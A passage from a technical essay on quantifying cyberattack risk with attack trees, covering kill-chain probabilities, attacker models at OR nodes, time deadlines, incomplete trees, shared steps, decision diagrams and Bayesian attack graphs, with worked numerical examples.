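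The calculation may still be correct, because an expert asked about stage 3 "given stage 2" will probably picture an attacker who has completed every earlier stage and give the number that the full chain rule needs. But it seems unwise to rely on this when stating the full condition takes only a few more words. An earlier elicitation study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), made each step conditional on completing all the prior ones.

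### The "break one link" argument

Kill chains are popular with defenders partly because of the argument by Hutchins and colleagues that attackers have no inherent advantage. It has four premises:

1. An attacker has to get through every stage to reach the objective.
2. One effective defence at any stage therefore stops the attempt.
3. The attacker will try again and will reuse tools and infrastructure, because replacing everything each time costs too much.
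4. Defenders who study each attempt can recognise the reused parts, and can improve their defences faster than the attacker changes methods.

They conclude that a persistent attacker's chance of success falls with each attempt.

The second premise is the chain rule with one factor set to zero. Defences that work only some of the time also help, because halving any factor halves the product if the others stay the same. Seven defences that each stop one attack in ten together stop slightly more than half of attacks, if they fail independently. Hutchins and colleagues recommend defending as many stages as possible, rather than just one, so that an attacker who gets past one defence still meets the others.

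An attacker has to succeed at every stage of an attempt, but needs only one successful attempt. The familiar saying that defenders have to succeed every time and attackers only once is about repeated attempts, so it doesn't contradict the argument about stages within a single attempt.

If an attack has seven stages and each succeeds with probability 0.5, a single attempt succeeds with probability 0.008, but 89 independent attempts give the attacker a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers can often do much better, because they don't have to start again from the beginning after a failure. An attacker who is already inside the network and fails to reach the database can try another way to reach it. With three independent tries at each stage, the attacker gets through each stage with probability 0.875 and the whole chain with probability 0.39. Three complete attempts,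 each starting from stage one, would succeed with probability only 0.02.

Attackers also don't have to start at stage one. One scenario that Murray and colleagues model begins with criminals buying stolen login details. A buyer who can skip four of the seven stages has three left, and if each stage has a 0.5 chance of success, the chance of completing the attack rises from 0.008 to 0.125. Defences at the skipped stages don't stop this attacker, and a dishonest employee may skip even more stages.

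Many attackers don't care which company they rob. An attack that succeeds against 1% of targets seems a minor threat to each target, but an attacker who tries it on 100 independent targets has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Anterola and colleagues account for this by multiplying the number of attacks by the probability of success and the harm from each success. A security manager at one company can reasonably consider only the 1%, but a government also has to consider the number of attacks.

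Proponents reasonably reply that repeated attempts aren't independent. In the 2009 case at Lockheed Martin, the attacker reused the installer and the backdoor, among other pieces, in the third attempt. The defenders had learned more about what to look for from each failed attempt.

Suppose an attacker's first attempt succeeds with probability 0.1. If that probability stays the same, 22 attempts give the attacker a 90% chance of at least one success. But if the defenders learn enough from each failure to halve the probability for the next attempt, the attacker's chance of at least one success stays below 20%, however many attempts there are.

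This depends heavily on the fourth premise. Defenders learn nothing from an attempt they didn't notice, and attackers learn from failures too. The reply also applies much better to an attacker who keeps returning to one company than to one who moves on, since the next company benefits only if the first shares what it found. Few companies have a response team like Lockheed Martin's.

### Steps in order

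So far the calculation has ignored how long the stages take. Time distinguishes an ordered AND node, whose steps must follow one another, from an ordinary one. *Attack time analysis in dynamic attack trees via integer linear programming* (2021) points out that the two give the same result for cost, skill and probability.

People who draw attack trees haven't always distinguished AND nodes whose steps must happen in order from those whose steps can happen in any order. Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues (2015) gave the ordered node its first formal definition in *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction*. They found that earlier work had handled order by treating every AND node as ordered, drawing extra links between steps, or adding a new type of node.

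Jhawar and colleagues show why the choice matters by comparing two routes to the same goal. The first has three steps that must be done in order and take 3, 5 and 7 units of time, for a total of 15. The second has two steps that take 8 and 9 units, but the attacker can do both at once, so the route takes 9. An analyst who wrongly treated those two steps as ordered would calculate 17 units for the second route and conclude that the first was faster.

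An ordered tree can also help defenders follow an attack in progress. Kordy and colleagues describe "enhanced attack trees", which Çamtepe and Yener introduced in 2006 to detect intrusions. In these trees, a step can be available only during a certain period. Each subgoal also has a "confidence", meaning the attacker's chance of reaching the final goal from there, but it is calculated as the share of the attack's steps completed so far. That share isn't a probability, since an attacker who has completed three of four steps has a confidence of 75% even if the last step almost never works.

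### Success before a deadline

An attack that would take ten years is usually no threat, even if it is sure to work. *Time-Dependent Analysis of Attacks* (Arnold, Hermanns and colleagues, 2014) therefore calculates the probability that an attack succeeds within a given time. Each basic step gets a probability distribution for how long it takes, instead of a single probability. An OR node takes as long as its fastest branch, and the two kinds of AND node combine durations as in Jhawar and colleagues' example.

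Arnold and colleagues suggest using the exponential distribution if experts can estimate only the average duration of a step. The chance of finishing in the next day is then the same however long the attacker has already worked on the step. A step with a mean duration of 10 days is complete within t days with probability 1 − e^(−t/10), or 0.865 for t = 20.

If an attacker has 20 days to complete two independent steps of this kind and works on both at once, the probabilities multiply, and the chance of success is 0.865 × 0.865 = 0.75. If the attacker works on them in sequence, there are two ways to miss the deadline. Either neither step is complete by day 20, which has probability e⁻² = 0.135, or only the first is complete, which has probability 2e⁻² = 0.271. The chance of success is then 0.59.

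The gap widens quickly as steps are added. With seven such steps, the attacker meets the 20-day deadline with probability 0.36 in parallel but only 0.005 in sequence. Multiplying each stage's chance of meeting the deadline on its own can badly overestimate the attacker's chance of completing a kill chain in time, because it allows every stage the full 20 days.

Arnold and colleagues' own example contains this mistake. In their bank-robbery tree, the robber breaks in, opens the safe and escapes, in that order. They first ignore the order and multiply the steps' probabilities, which gives a 0.57 chance of success within one unit of time. They then report that the time-dependent calculation also gives 0.57, which cannot be right because the break-in and escape alone have only a 0.54 chance of fitting into one unit of time. Adding the three durations, as their method requires, gives a probability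 of about 0.28. Their proof that the two calculations agree covers only trees without ordered nodes.

Deadlines also change which stages matter most. In a simple product, raising any factor by a tenth raises the result by a tenth, but in a sequence with a deadline, speeding up a slow stage helps the attacker far more than speeding up a quick one. Arnold and colleagues tested this on an attack tree for Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged Iranian nuclear enrichment, using assumed durations. They doubled the speed of one step at a time. Infecting the control computer twice as fast raised the chance of success within 40 days by 17.6%, and collecting data twice as fast raised it by 15.1%. For most of the other steps, the increase was below 1%.

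Their model is rather pessimistic because every step in it eventually succeeds, and so does every attack if the attacker has unlimited time. Arnold and colleagues accept this and write that any system can be compromised "given enough time". But some steps never work, for example if the flaw the attacker hopes to use isn't there. An analyst can allow for this by also giving each step a probability of working at all. If each of the two steps above works with probability 0.8, independently of the other, the chance of finishing both in sequence within 20 days falls from 0.59 to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.59, or 0.38.

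The deadline usually depends on the defender. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) models a defender who checks the system at random intervals, so the attacker has to complete every step before the next check. Suppose the time to the next check is also exponential, with a mean of 20 days. The attacker is then twice as likely to finish each 10-day step before the check as after it, so the probability of finishing each step in time is 2/3. By the chain rule, the probability of finishing both in time is 4/9, or 0.44.

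A defender needs time to stop an attack after detecting it. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) counts an attack as prevented only if the time to detect it plus the time to act against it is shorter than the time the attacker needs to do harm. If the defender in this example needs five days to shut the attacker out after a check, the attacker's chance of success rises from 0.44 to 0.56. Even if the defender detected the attack the moment it began, the attacker would succeed 9% of the time by finishing both steps within those five days.

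## Steps that are alternatives: several routes to one goal

Multiplication combines the probabilities of the stages an attacker has to complete, but the database-theft tree also has two OR nodes, and the diagram doesn't show how to combine their branches. If the attacker tries them, phishing works with probability 0.3 and the attack on a vulnerable server with probability 0.2. The chance of a foothold depends on whether the attacker tries both, picks the better one, or knows how to do only one.

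An attacker who tries every branch fails only if all of them fail. For two independent branches with success probabilities p and q, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). An attacker who has one try and knows the odds takes the branch more likely to succeed, so the chance of success is max(p, q). If the analyst knows only that the attacker will take the first branch with probability w and the second with probability 1 − w, the chance of success is the weighted average wp + (1 − w)q.

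| What the attacker does at each OR node | Foothold | Access | Whole theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries every branch | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.132 |
| Takes the likeliest branch | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.075 |
| Takes one branch at even odds | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.044 |

The last column multiplies the first two by 0.5, the chance of copying the data out. The same tree with the same leaf values gives answers that differ by a factor of three. Their order is always the same, because an average can't exceed the largest value in it, and a second try can't lower the chance of success as long as it doesn't interfere with the first.

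### Yager's two attackers

*OWA trees and their role in security modeling using attack trees* (Yager, 2006) distinguishes an attacker who tries every available action until one works from one who picks only the action most likely to work. According to Kordy and colleagues, who date the proposal to 2005, Yager added the second kind of attacker because he thought it unrealistic in most situations to assume that an attacker can try everything.

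An OWA (ordered weighted averaging) node can represent requirements between "all" and "at least one", such as "most" or "half of them". It also suits cases where the analyst doesn't know how many actions the attacker will need. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that either the administrator password or the faulty settings alone will open the database, and a 0.2 chance that the attacker needs both. An attacker who tries everything gets in with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50. An attacker who takes the action most likely to succeed, and adds the other only if both are needed, gets in with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42.

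### Which attackers fit which rule

The assumption that every route is tried fits attackers with plenty of time and little to lose from failing, such as a well-funded intelligence service or a criminal running automatic tools from abroad. It also fits a company that faces several attackers. If one gang phishes and another attacks servers, each gang takes only one route, but the chance that at least one gains a foothold is still 0.44.

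Analysts often use this rule without saying that it assumes such an attacker. In *Predicting Cyber Attack Probability using Probabilistic Attack Trees*, Bryant (2025) combines the OR branches of a tree for a hypothetical military drone as independent events. But Bryant defines the probability as the chance that an attack succeeds once the adversary has decided on that approach, so combining several approaches this way assumes an adversary who decides on all of them. The rule is less of a problem for leaves that involve no choice of method, such as Bryant's 0.002 chance that one of the drone's 200 operators is a malicious insider.

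Choosing the branch most likely to succeed fits an attacker who has studied the target and gets one chance, such as a dishonest employee who will lose all access when caught. Nicoletti and colleagues use this rule to compare espionage campaigns. They describe the attacker as omniscient, meaning that it knows the tree and all its probabilities. They call the result a worst case, which is true only among attackers who take a single route. An attacker who doesn't know any of the probabilities but has time to try both branches at every choice steals the database with probability 0.132, compared with 0.075 for the omniscient attacker.

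The weighted average fits an attacker who has one speciality that the defender doesn't know. The analyst then needs the probability that the attacker will take each branch. The technique counts that Nicoletti and colleagues took from MITRE ATT&CK are somewhat useful here, because they are related to how often attackers choose a technique, though they are poor estimates of how often it succeeds. But the records favour techniques that work. Suppose attackers choose phishing and server attacks equally often, and the two succeed at rates of 0.3 and 0.2. Phishing will then account for 60% of the successes, and an analyst who counts only successes will set w at 0.6 instead of 0.5.

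A single attacker can behave differently at different nodes. A company may ignore failed attempts from outside because they are common, so the attacker can try both ways in. Inside the network, one failed attempt to open the database might end the intrusion. This attacker's probability of success is 0.44 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.11.

### When a failure raises the alarm

The rule for trying everything assumes that failing on one branch doesn't affect the others. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) avoids this issue by assuming that the attacker attempts all the chosen steps at the same time, so an alarm comes too late to change the attacker's plan. The paper mentions the alternative, in which the attacker makes one attempt at a time and reallocates the remaining budget based on the results.

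When the attacker makes one attempt at a time, the order can matter. Suppose a failed server attack leads the company to warn its staff, so that phishing then works with probability 0.1 instead of 0.3. An attacker who starts with the server gains a foothold with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, which is worse than the 0.3 from phishing alone. Suppose also that a failed phishing campaign leads the company to check its servers, so that the server attack then works with probability 0.05 instead of 0.2. Starting with phishing gives 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.335, which is better than phishing alone but far below the 0.44 for independent attempts.

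If any failure closed every other route, the attacker could do no better than try the branch most likely to succeed, and the overall probability of success would equal that branch's probability. The better a company is at noticing failed attempts and acting on them, the closer the overall probability comes to this maximum. Describing attackers who also weigh the cost of each attempt, or the penalty for being caught, requires a fuller model of choice.

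### Minimal attacks

To compare whole routes instead of working node by node, analysts list the tree's minimal attacks. *ATM* (Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, 2023) defines an attack as a set of basic steps. An attack is successful if its steps reach the root, and minimal if no smaller part of the set would. For example, an attacker targeting the ground-station database of a small satellite has to phish for login details, log in with them, and then use either a faulty setting or a software flaw to gain administrator privileges. That makes two minimal attacks, one using the faulty setting and one using the flaw. An attack that used both would also succeed, but it wouldn't be minimal.

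The four basic routes through the database-theft tree are its minimal attacks. Five larger sets of steps also reach the goal, because the attacker can use both branches at one or both OR nodes.

| Minimal attack | Chance that every step works |
|---|---|
| Phishing, found password, copying | 0.075 |
| Vulnerable server, found password, copying | 0.05 |
| Phishing, misconfigured database, copying | 0.03 |
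| Vulnerable server, misconfigured database, copying | 0.02 |

The largest of these numbers is the probability of success for an attacker who takes the likeliest branches, and their average is the probability for one who chooses between branches at even odds. The 0.132 for an attacker who tries everything is harder to derive from them. Treating the four routes as independent gives 0.165, which is too high because they share steps.

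The list is useful to defenders because blocking at least one step in every minimal attack blocks the goal, but it leaves out backup plans. Nicoletti and colleagues note that, for the measures they study, searching only the minimal attacks gives the same result as searching all successful attacks. This holds for probability because they multiply the values of all the steps in an attack, so adding a step cannot raise the result. Adding the server attack as a backup for phishing in the most likely route lowers the product from 0.075 to 0.015, but it raises the attacker's actual chance of stealing the database to 0.11.

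### Many weak routes

Reporting only the most likely route introduces little error when one route dominates. *Composite Metrics for Network Security Analysis* (2020) describes a network with two paths to the same target machine, which succeed with probabilities 0.03 and 0.14. The paper combines the alternatives within each machine as if the attacker tried them all, but between paths it takes the maximum and reports 0.14. If the attacker tried both paths and the steps were independent, the probability would be about 0.16, so 0.14 is close enough for most purposes.

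When there are many routes, the probability that the likeliest one works can be far below the attacker's overall chance of success. Suppose one company has a single way in that works with probability 0.2, and another has twenty independent ways in that each work with probability 0.05. Judged by the likeliest route alone, the second company has a quarter of the first's risk. Against an attacker who tries every route, its risk is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 0.64, more than three times the first's. Nicoletti and colleagues say of their measure that a system with a higher maximum will generally be less secure, but in this example the company with the lower maximum is less secure.

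The maximum also stays the same if the company with twenty weak routes opens twenty more or closes nineteen, so a manager who tracked only the maximum would have no reason to close any of the routes.

The same problem can arise whenever someone assesses a list of dangers one at a time. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) is about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. In one example, the paper argues that an AI system poses no cyber risk by identifying the critical ways it could do harm and showing that none poses an unacceptable risk. A footnote states the presumption that acceptable risks don't add up to an unacceptable one, but they might. If thirty independent harms each have a 1% chance of occurring, there is a 26% chance that at least one occurs.

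### Missing branches

All these calculations cover only the routes somebody has drawn. This is the main weakness of any model of alternatives, and it is worse than the choice between rules, which an analyst can at least state and vary. The argument runs as follows:

1. The root value is correct for the routes in the tree.
2. The real system may have other routes.
3. An extra route never lowers the attacker's chance of success.

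The root value is therefore a lower bound. If the listed routes alone give the attacker a 40% chance, the real chance is at least 40%, so the value can support a warning. People often want reassurance from the calculation, but a lower bound can't provide it, because a calculated chance of 0.1% is compatible with a real chance of 90%.

Each premise can be false. Leaf values may be too high, and the analyst may have forgotten a necessary step under an AND node. Either error makes the attack look easier than it is. A forgotten step is easier to find than a forgotten branch, because testers who follow the tree will get stuck where the step is missing but will never come across the missing branch.

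The third premise usually holds, since an attacker can ignore a route that isn't worth taking. For attack trees, Nicoletti and colleagues call this property coherence, meaning that adding steps to a successful attack never makes it fail. The premise does not hold for a decoy, which a company sets up so that attackers waste their attempt on it and reveal themselves. It also does not hold for the weighted average. If the attacker picks at random among three ways in instead of two, and the new one works with probability 0.05, the chance of a foothold falls from 0.25 to 0.18. Adding a forgotten branch can therefore make the system look safer under this rule, so the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

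Unlike a failing relay, an attacker looks for routes that the analyst forgot. Once a company has defended every branch in its attack tree, the routes that remain attractive are disproportionately those missing from the tree. Even people who design a network to be attacked can miss routes. AI agents solved Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated network for testing attacks), by routes its builders had not planted.

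Some authors say that the completeness of their list is an assumption. *Safety case template for frontier AI* makes the completeness of its list of risks a separate claim, which critics can challenge. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines a related inference, that no novel AI-enabled cyberattack will cause more than $1 billion of damage within seven days of detection because no novel cyberattack has done so in the past. The paper acknowledges that this argument is incomplete, and a list of past attacks is a poor guide to novel ones.

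### Generating the tree from a model of the system

One response is to let software draw the tree. Wideł and colleagues observe that two experts may draw trees for the same system that contain different attacks, and that starting from a library of common patterns produces generic trees. They discuss several programs that start from a description of the system instead. For one of these, ATSyRA, the analyst describes a building's zones, doors, keys, badges and alarms, and specifies the attacker's starting point and goal, for example to get from outside a military building to an office where a secret document is printing. The software searches for sequences of actions that reach the goal and puts them under one OR node. It then groups related actions, using rules written by experts, so that people can read the result.

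Software can also check a hand-drawn tree. In one method that Wideł and colleagues describe, the program compares the ways to reach a subgoal in the system model with the ways covered by the subgoal's branches. If the model contains a way to gain a foothold that is neither phishing nor a server attack, the program reports that the branches don't cover the goal.

*Quantifying the Risk of Software Attacks Using Formal Verification* (Lanzinger, Reiche and colleagues, 2026) turns the lower bound into an upper bound. It combines a model of a program's components with a check of its source code. For each part of the program, a verification tool looks for conditions under which the code provably behaves correctly. The method treats every situation outside those conditions as a possible weakness and works out which attacker actions could create it. The resulting tree may contain attacks that would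 fail in practice, but it contains every attack that can succeed under the given models of the system and the attacker.

Lanzinger and colleagues test the method on CoRReCt, a system that runs the same program on two untrusted machines and releases the output only if a trusted comparator finds that both agree. Their analysis covers attacks that crash the comparator or falsify its result, but not attacks that leak information. They assume that the connections between the machines are secure and that the organisation keeps intruders away from the hardware, so the tree has no branch for physical tampering. They also translated the comparator from Python into Java for the analysis, so the proof applies to the translation rather than the original code. Even with these limits, a proof that covers so much is far better than a list of attacks written from memory.

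Generated trees can become very large, and cutting them down again leaves out possible attacks. *Towards Efficient Attack Tree Generation from Attack Graphs for Unobservable Target Analysis* (2026) deals with attackers whose movements the defender can no longer see. Its method first narrows the network to places the attacker could have reached, then ranks the valuable targets there and builds a small tree for a chosen target. This suits a defender with minutes to act, but it would underestimate total risk because the attacker may want a lower-ranked target.

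### Leaving room for unknown routes

An analyst can also add a leaf for "any other route" to cover routes missing from the list. If the listed routes give a success probability of 0.132 and the analyst allows an independent 0.05 for the rest, the total becomes 1 − 0.868 × 0.95, or about 0.175. The relative effect is much larger for a well-defended system. If the listed routes give only 0.001, the same allowance raises the total to about 0.051. Halving the risk on every listed route would then barely change the total, so further work on the known leaves would be wasted.

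Bryant comes close to this with the drone. One leaf represents an adversary who makes the communications link switch to unencrypted commands. Bryant gives the leaf a probability of 0.0 because the design doesn't allow that switch, but keeps it in the tree so that testers will still consider it. He concedes that a small number might be better in case an adversary finds a way around the design. A small number would be safer, since a zero under an OR node has no effect on the root when the attacker tries everything or takes the most likely branch.

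Choosing the number is hard. Two independent lists can give a rough estimate of how many routes are missing, using the capture-recapture method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one expert lists 20 routes, another lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second expert found half of the first expert's routes. If the second expert also found half of all routes, there are 30 in total. The two lists together contain 25, so about five are missing. But experts with the same training tend to think of the same routes, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate also doesn't show how likely the missing routes are to work.

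Past intrusions are another possible source. If a quarter of successful intrusions used routes missing from the victims' trees, an analyst might divide the calculated 0.132 by 0.75 and get 0.176. The same correction gives only 0.0013 for the well-defended system, which is hard to believe. Attackers who find the usual routes closed will look for others, so a share measured at ordinary companies is probably too small for a well-defended one.

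### Sending people to look

The remaining option is to hire a red team, a group of specialists who attack the system with its owner's permission. The team has to be free to use any route, because a test that works through the leaves one by one can improve their probability estimates but can't show that the list is complete.

A red team that finds a usable route missing from the tree shows that the tree is incomplete. Finding nothing is weaker evidence that the tree is complete, and its strength depends on how good the team is. Suppose there is an even chance that a usable unlisted route exists, and a team would find it half the time if it does. After one search that finds nothing, the probability that such a route exists falls from 1/2 to 1/3. After three independent searches that find nothing, it is 1/9. But if all three teams use the same tools and would overlook the same things, the second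 and third searches add no information, and the probability stays at 1/3. A real attacker may also have years to look, while a red team usually has weeks.

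## Steps that depend on one another

The steps of an attack can depend on one another for three reasons. One action, such as stealing a password that opens both the network and the database, may appear in several places in the tree. One step may change the chance that another works, because the attacker learned something useful or set off an alarm. Or two steps may both depend on something that isn't in the tree, such as the attacker's skill or a badly run network.

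It helps to distinguish these three kinds of dependence because each needs a different correction. If a step is shared, the analyst has to change the calculation but needs no new estimates. If one step affects another, the analyst needs conditional probabilities, and if steps have a common cause, an estimate of how likely each step is to succeed with and without that cause.

### Shared steps

Suppose the employee who may fall for the phishing message is a database administrator, and the stolen password opens both the company's network and the database:

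```
Steal the database (AND)
├── Gain a foothold (OR)
│   ├── Phishing                        0.3
│   └── Vulnerable server               0.2
├── Get access to the database (OR)
│   ├── Phishing (the same event)       0.3
│   └── Misconfigured database          0.2
└── Copy the data out                   0.5
```

An analyst who works upwards one node at a time gets 0.44 for each OR node, and 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.097 for the theft. To get the right answer, the analyst has to treat the cases where the phishing works and where it fails separately. If it works, the attacker needs only the copy, so the theft succeeds with probability 0.5. If it fails, the attacker needs the server, the misconfigured database and the copy, which all work with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.02. The theft therefore succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.164.

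The first calculation is too low because it allows for the phishing to work for the foothold but fail for the database, which is impossible if both depend on a single event. It would be correct if the attacker needed two separate campaigns with independent outcomes. So when two leaves share a label, the analyst has to decide whether they stand for one event or two.

Cost calculations can go wrong in the same way. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, give an example of the same shape where the shared step costs 2 and the other two cost 3 and 4. An analyst working node by node picks the shared step at both OR nodes and counts its cost twice, for a total of 4, although the attacker pays only 2. They explain that the calculation at each node uses only what lies below it, so it can't account for a neighbouring node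 that relies on the same step. Fault-tree analysts knew about this problem long before attack trees existed.

The simple method of calculating node by node still works for some measures. An attack requires as much skill as its hardest step, and needing the same skill twice does not raise that requirement. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that the method gives the right minimum skill even when steps are shared.

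Schneier's idea was to reuse a whole tree as a single leaf of a larger one, but when calculating probabilities, this is safe only if no step in the smaller tree also appears elsewhere in the larger one.

### Binary decision diagrams

Splitting the calculation by whether phishing works was easy with one shared step. A binary decision diagram does the same for any number of them. The analyst, or more often a program, builds it as follows:

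1. Write the tree as a logical formula. Here the theft succeeds if (phishing or server) and (phishing or misconfiguration) and copying.
2. Choose an order for the basic steps, for example phishing, server, misconfiguration, copying.
3. Take the first step and simplify the formula twice, once assuming that the step works and once assuming that it fails. If phishing works, only "copying" remains. If it fails, "server and misconfiguration and copying" remains.
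4. Repeat with the next step that still matters, until every path ends in success or failure.
5. Wherever two paths leave the same formula, merge them. Both paths in this example arrive at "copying", so the diagram needs only one decision point for it.

The probabilities are then calculated from the bottom up. At each decision point, the chance of reaching the goal is p × (chance if the step works) + (1 − p) × (chance if it fails), where p is the probability that the step works.

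| Decision point | If it works | If it fails | Chance of theft from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Success | Failure | 0.5 |
| Misconfigured database | Copying | Failure | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 |
| Vulnerable server | Misconfigured database | Failure | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |
| Phishing | Copying | Vulnerable server | 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.164 |

This works because no path passes the same step twice. It still assumes that different basic steps are independent.

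The method for total probability comes from fault trees. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues adapt it to other measures, including the probability of the most likely attack. For that, they replace the weighted sum at each decision point with the larger of the value without the step and p times the value with it. The most likely attack in the example is phishing and then copying, with a probability of 0.15. Node-by-node calculation would give 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.045.

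### The cost of an exact answer

Once the diagram exists, the calculation visits each decision point once, so its running time is proportional to the size of the diagram. But the diagram can be exponentially larger than the tree, and its size can depend heavily on the order of the steps. For example, a tree might have ten alternative routes with two steps each and no steps in common. The diagram has 20 decision points if the two steps of each route are next to each other in the order, but 2,046 if all the first steps come before all the second steps. Finding the best order is a hard problem, though rules of thumb often find a good one.

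A cleverer method is unlikely to avoid this difficulty entirely. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that finding a smallest successful attack in a tree with shared steps is NP-hard. A method that was fast on every such tree would also give fast solutions to a very large class of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

Computing the total probability, which their theorem doesn't cover, is also hard. If every leaf has a probability of 0.5, all 2ⁿ combinations of success and failure among n steps are equally likely. Multiplying the root's probability by 2ⁿ then gives the number of combinations that reach the goal, and counting them is at least as hard as any problem in that class. Other researchers have therefore applied model counting, which counts the solutions of a logical formula, to attack trees. Lanzinger and colleagues cite one such method that supports shared branches.

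These are worst cases, and diagrams for real trees are often small. Analysts can also save time by finding parts of the tree that share no steps with the rest, solving each part separately, and replacing it with a single leaf. Trees that combine shared steps with ordered AND nodes are harder, and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues leave finding an efficient method for them as an open problem.

### When one step changes the odds of another

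Analysts use a Bayesian network when one step affects another, such as when reading the administrator's mail makes the database easier for an attacker to open. A decision diagram can't represent this dependence. A Bayesian network is a graph of uncertain events in which an arrow from one event to another means that the second event's probability depends on the first. Each event has a table with one probability for every combination of outcomes of its direct predecessors. The probability of a complete set of outcomes is the product of one entry from each table. This is the chain rule, leaving out conditions that don't change the probabilities.

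*A Probabilistic Framework for Security Scenarios with Dependent Actions* (Kordy, Pouly and Schweitzer, 2014) combines a tree, which represents the logic, with a Bayesian network that covers only the basic steps. The probability of the root is the sum of the probabilities of all combinations of outcomes that satisfy the tree.

One example is a virus that infects a computer. The attacker has to deliver the file by e-mail or USB stick, and the file has to run. Antivirus software stops the attack if the defender has installed it and it is running, unless the attacker has replaced it with a fake. If the tree's six basic steps were independent, six probabilities would be enough, but the network has twelve because some steps depend on others. For example, the antivirus runs with probability 0.9 if the defender has installed it and 0 otherwise.

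Adding up the successful combinations gives an infection probability of 0.292. Using the overall probability of each step and assuming independence gives 0.303. The two results are close because two large errors happen to cancel. Assuming independence gives a probability of 0.39 that the attacker delivers the virus and it runs, compared with 0.47 in the network. It also gives a probability of 0.32 that the antivirus is both installed and running, compared with 0.54 in the network.

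The errors no longer cancel when someone uses the model to make a decision. Without antivirus, the infection probability would be 0.47 according to the network and 0.39 under independence. So the antivirus reduces the risk by 18 percentage points, but the analyst who assumed independence would estimate only 9 and might decide it wasn't worth the money.

Calculating all this by brute force takes too long for large trees. Kordy and colleagues remove one variable at a time, multiplying only the tables that contain it, so the amount of work depends on the size of the largest intermediate table rather than on the total number of variables. In their example, this reduced the bound on the work from 2¹¹ to 2⁵ and the running time from 3.4 seconds to 0.03. Whether a large tree allows a similar reduction depends on how interconnected its dependencies are.

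Others convert the whole tree into a Bayesian network. *Modeling Interdependent Cybersecurity Threats Using Bayesian Networks* (2025) does this for a car's infotainment system. An analyst can then calculate, for example, the probability that an attacker controls the car's internal network given that someone has detected tampering with the onboard computer. Such a conversion handles shared steps, but the tree's leaves, which become the network's starting points, stay independent of one another unless the analyst adds arrows between them.

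### Bayesian attack graphs

Most work on dependence starts from attack graphs instead of trees. An attack graph, often generated from a network scan, shows how exploiting one weakness makes it possible to exploit the next. A Bayesian attack graph adds a probability table to each node. In their survey, Kordy and colleagues credit Liu and Man with first proposing Bayesian attack graphs in 2005.

Frigault and Wang (2008) objected that security metrics usually treated weaknesses as independent, even though exploiting one can make another easier to exploit. In *Measuring Network Security Using Dynamic Bayesian Network*, Frigault, Wang and colleagues (2008) give the example of a flaw found on two machines. After an attacker exploits it on one, exploiting it on the other may be easier, even if the graph shows no connection between the two attacks.

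Frigault (2010), in *Measuring Network Security Using Bayesian Network-Based Attack Graphs*, calculates how dependence between steps affects the attacker's chance of reaching the goal. Two steps each succeed with probability 0.3 and lead to a final step that succeeds with probability 0.4. If the attacker needs both and they are independent, the chance of reaching the goal is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.036. If success at the first step raises the second step's probability to 0.5, the chance rises to 0.06. But if either step is enough, the chance is 0.204 with or without this dependence, because the second step becomes easier only when the first has succeeded and the attacker no longer needs the second.

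That holds only if the analyst knows that the second step succeeds with probability 0.3 when the first has failed. Records of past attacks would more likely show the second step's overall success rate, which is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.36. Treating the steps as independent, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.36, would give a 0.55 chance that at least one works, instead of the correct 0.51.

An early choice can also affect a much later step. In another of Frigault's examples, the attacker can start in two ways, and in one of them the attacker learns something that raises the last step's probability of success from 0.4 to 0.8. This raises the chance of reaching the goal from 0.082 to 0.130.

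### A small table, worked through

In 2012, Poolsappasit, Dewri and Ray, in *Dynamic Security Risk Management Using Bayesian Attack Graphs*, illustrated the calculation with a server that has two flaws. A remote attacker is active with probability 0.7. An active attacker gets through the first flaw with probability 0.85 and the second with probability 0.7, and an inactive one gets through neither. The table for control of the server is:

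| First flaw | Second flaw | Chance of controlling the server |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited | Exploited | 1 |
| Exploited | Not exploited | 0.65 |
| Not exploited | Exploited | 1 |
| Not exploited | Not exploited | 0 |

If the attacker is active, the second flaw gives control of the server with probability 0.7. If that fails (probability 0.3), the attacker can still get through the first flaw and then take control, with probability 0.85 × 0.65. The total probability of control is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.85 × 0.65 = 0.866. Multiplying by the 0.7 probability that there is an active attacker gives 0.606.

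An analyst who calculated each exploit's overall probability (0.595 and 0.49) and then treated the two as independent would get 0.687. This is wrong because both exploits require an attacker to be present, so when one fails because nobody is attacking, the other fails too.

An analyst can also use a Bayesian network to reason from evidence back to its likely causes. If an administrator discovers that someone has taken over the server, the probability that the attacker exploited the second flaw rises from 0.49 to 0.49/0.606 = 0.81. Poolsappasit and colleagues get this answer, but their calculation overlooks the dependence between the two flaws. It uses the overall probability of the first flaw where it should use the probability given the second. The error doesn't change this result, because exploiting the second flaw always gives control of the server, but the same calculation for the first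 flaw would give 0.81 instead of the correct 0.88.

### Filling the tables from severity scores

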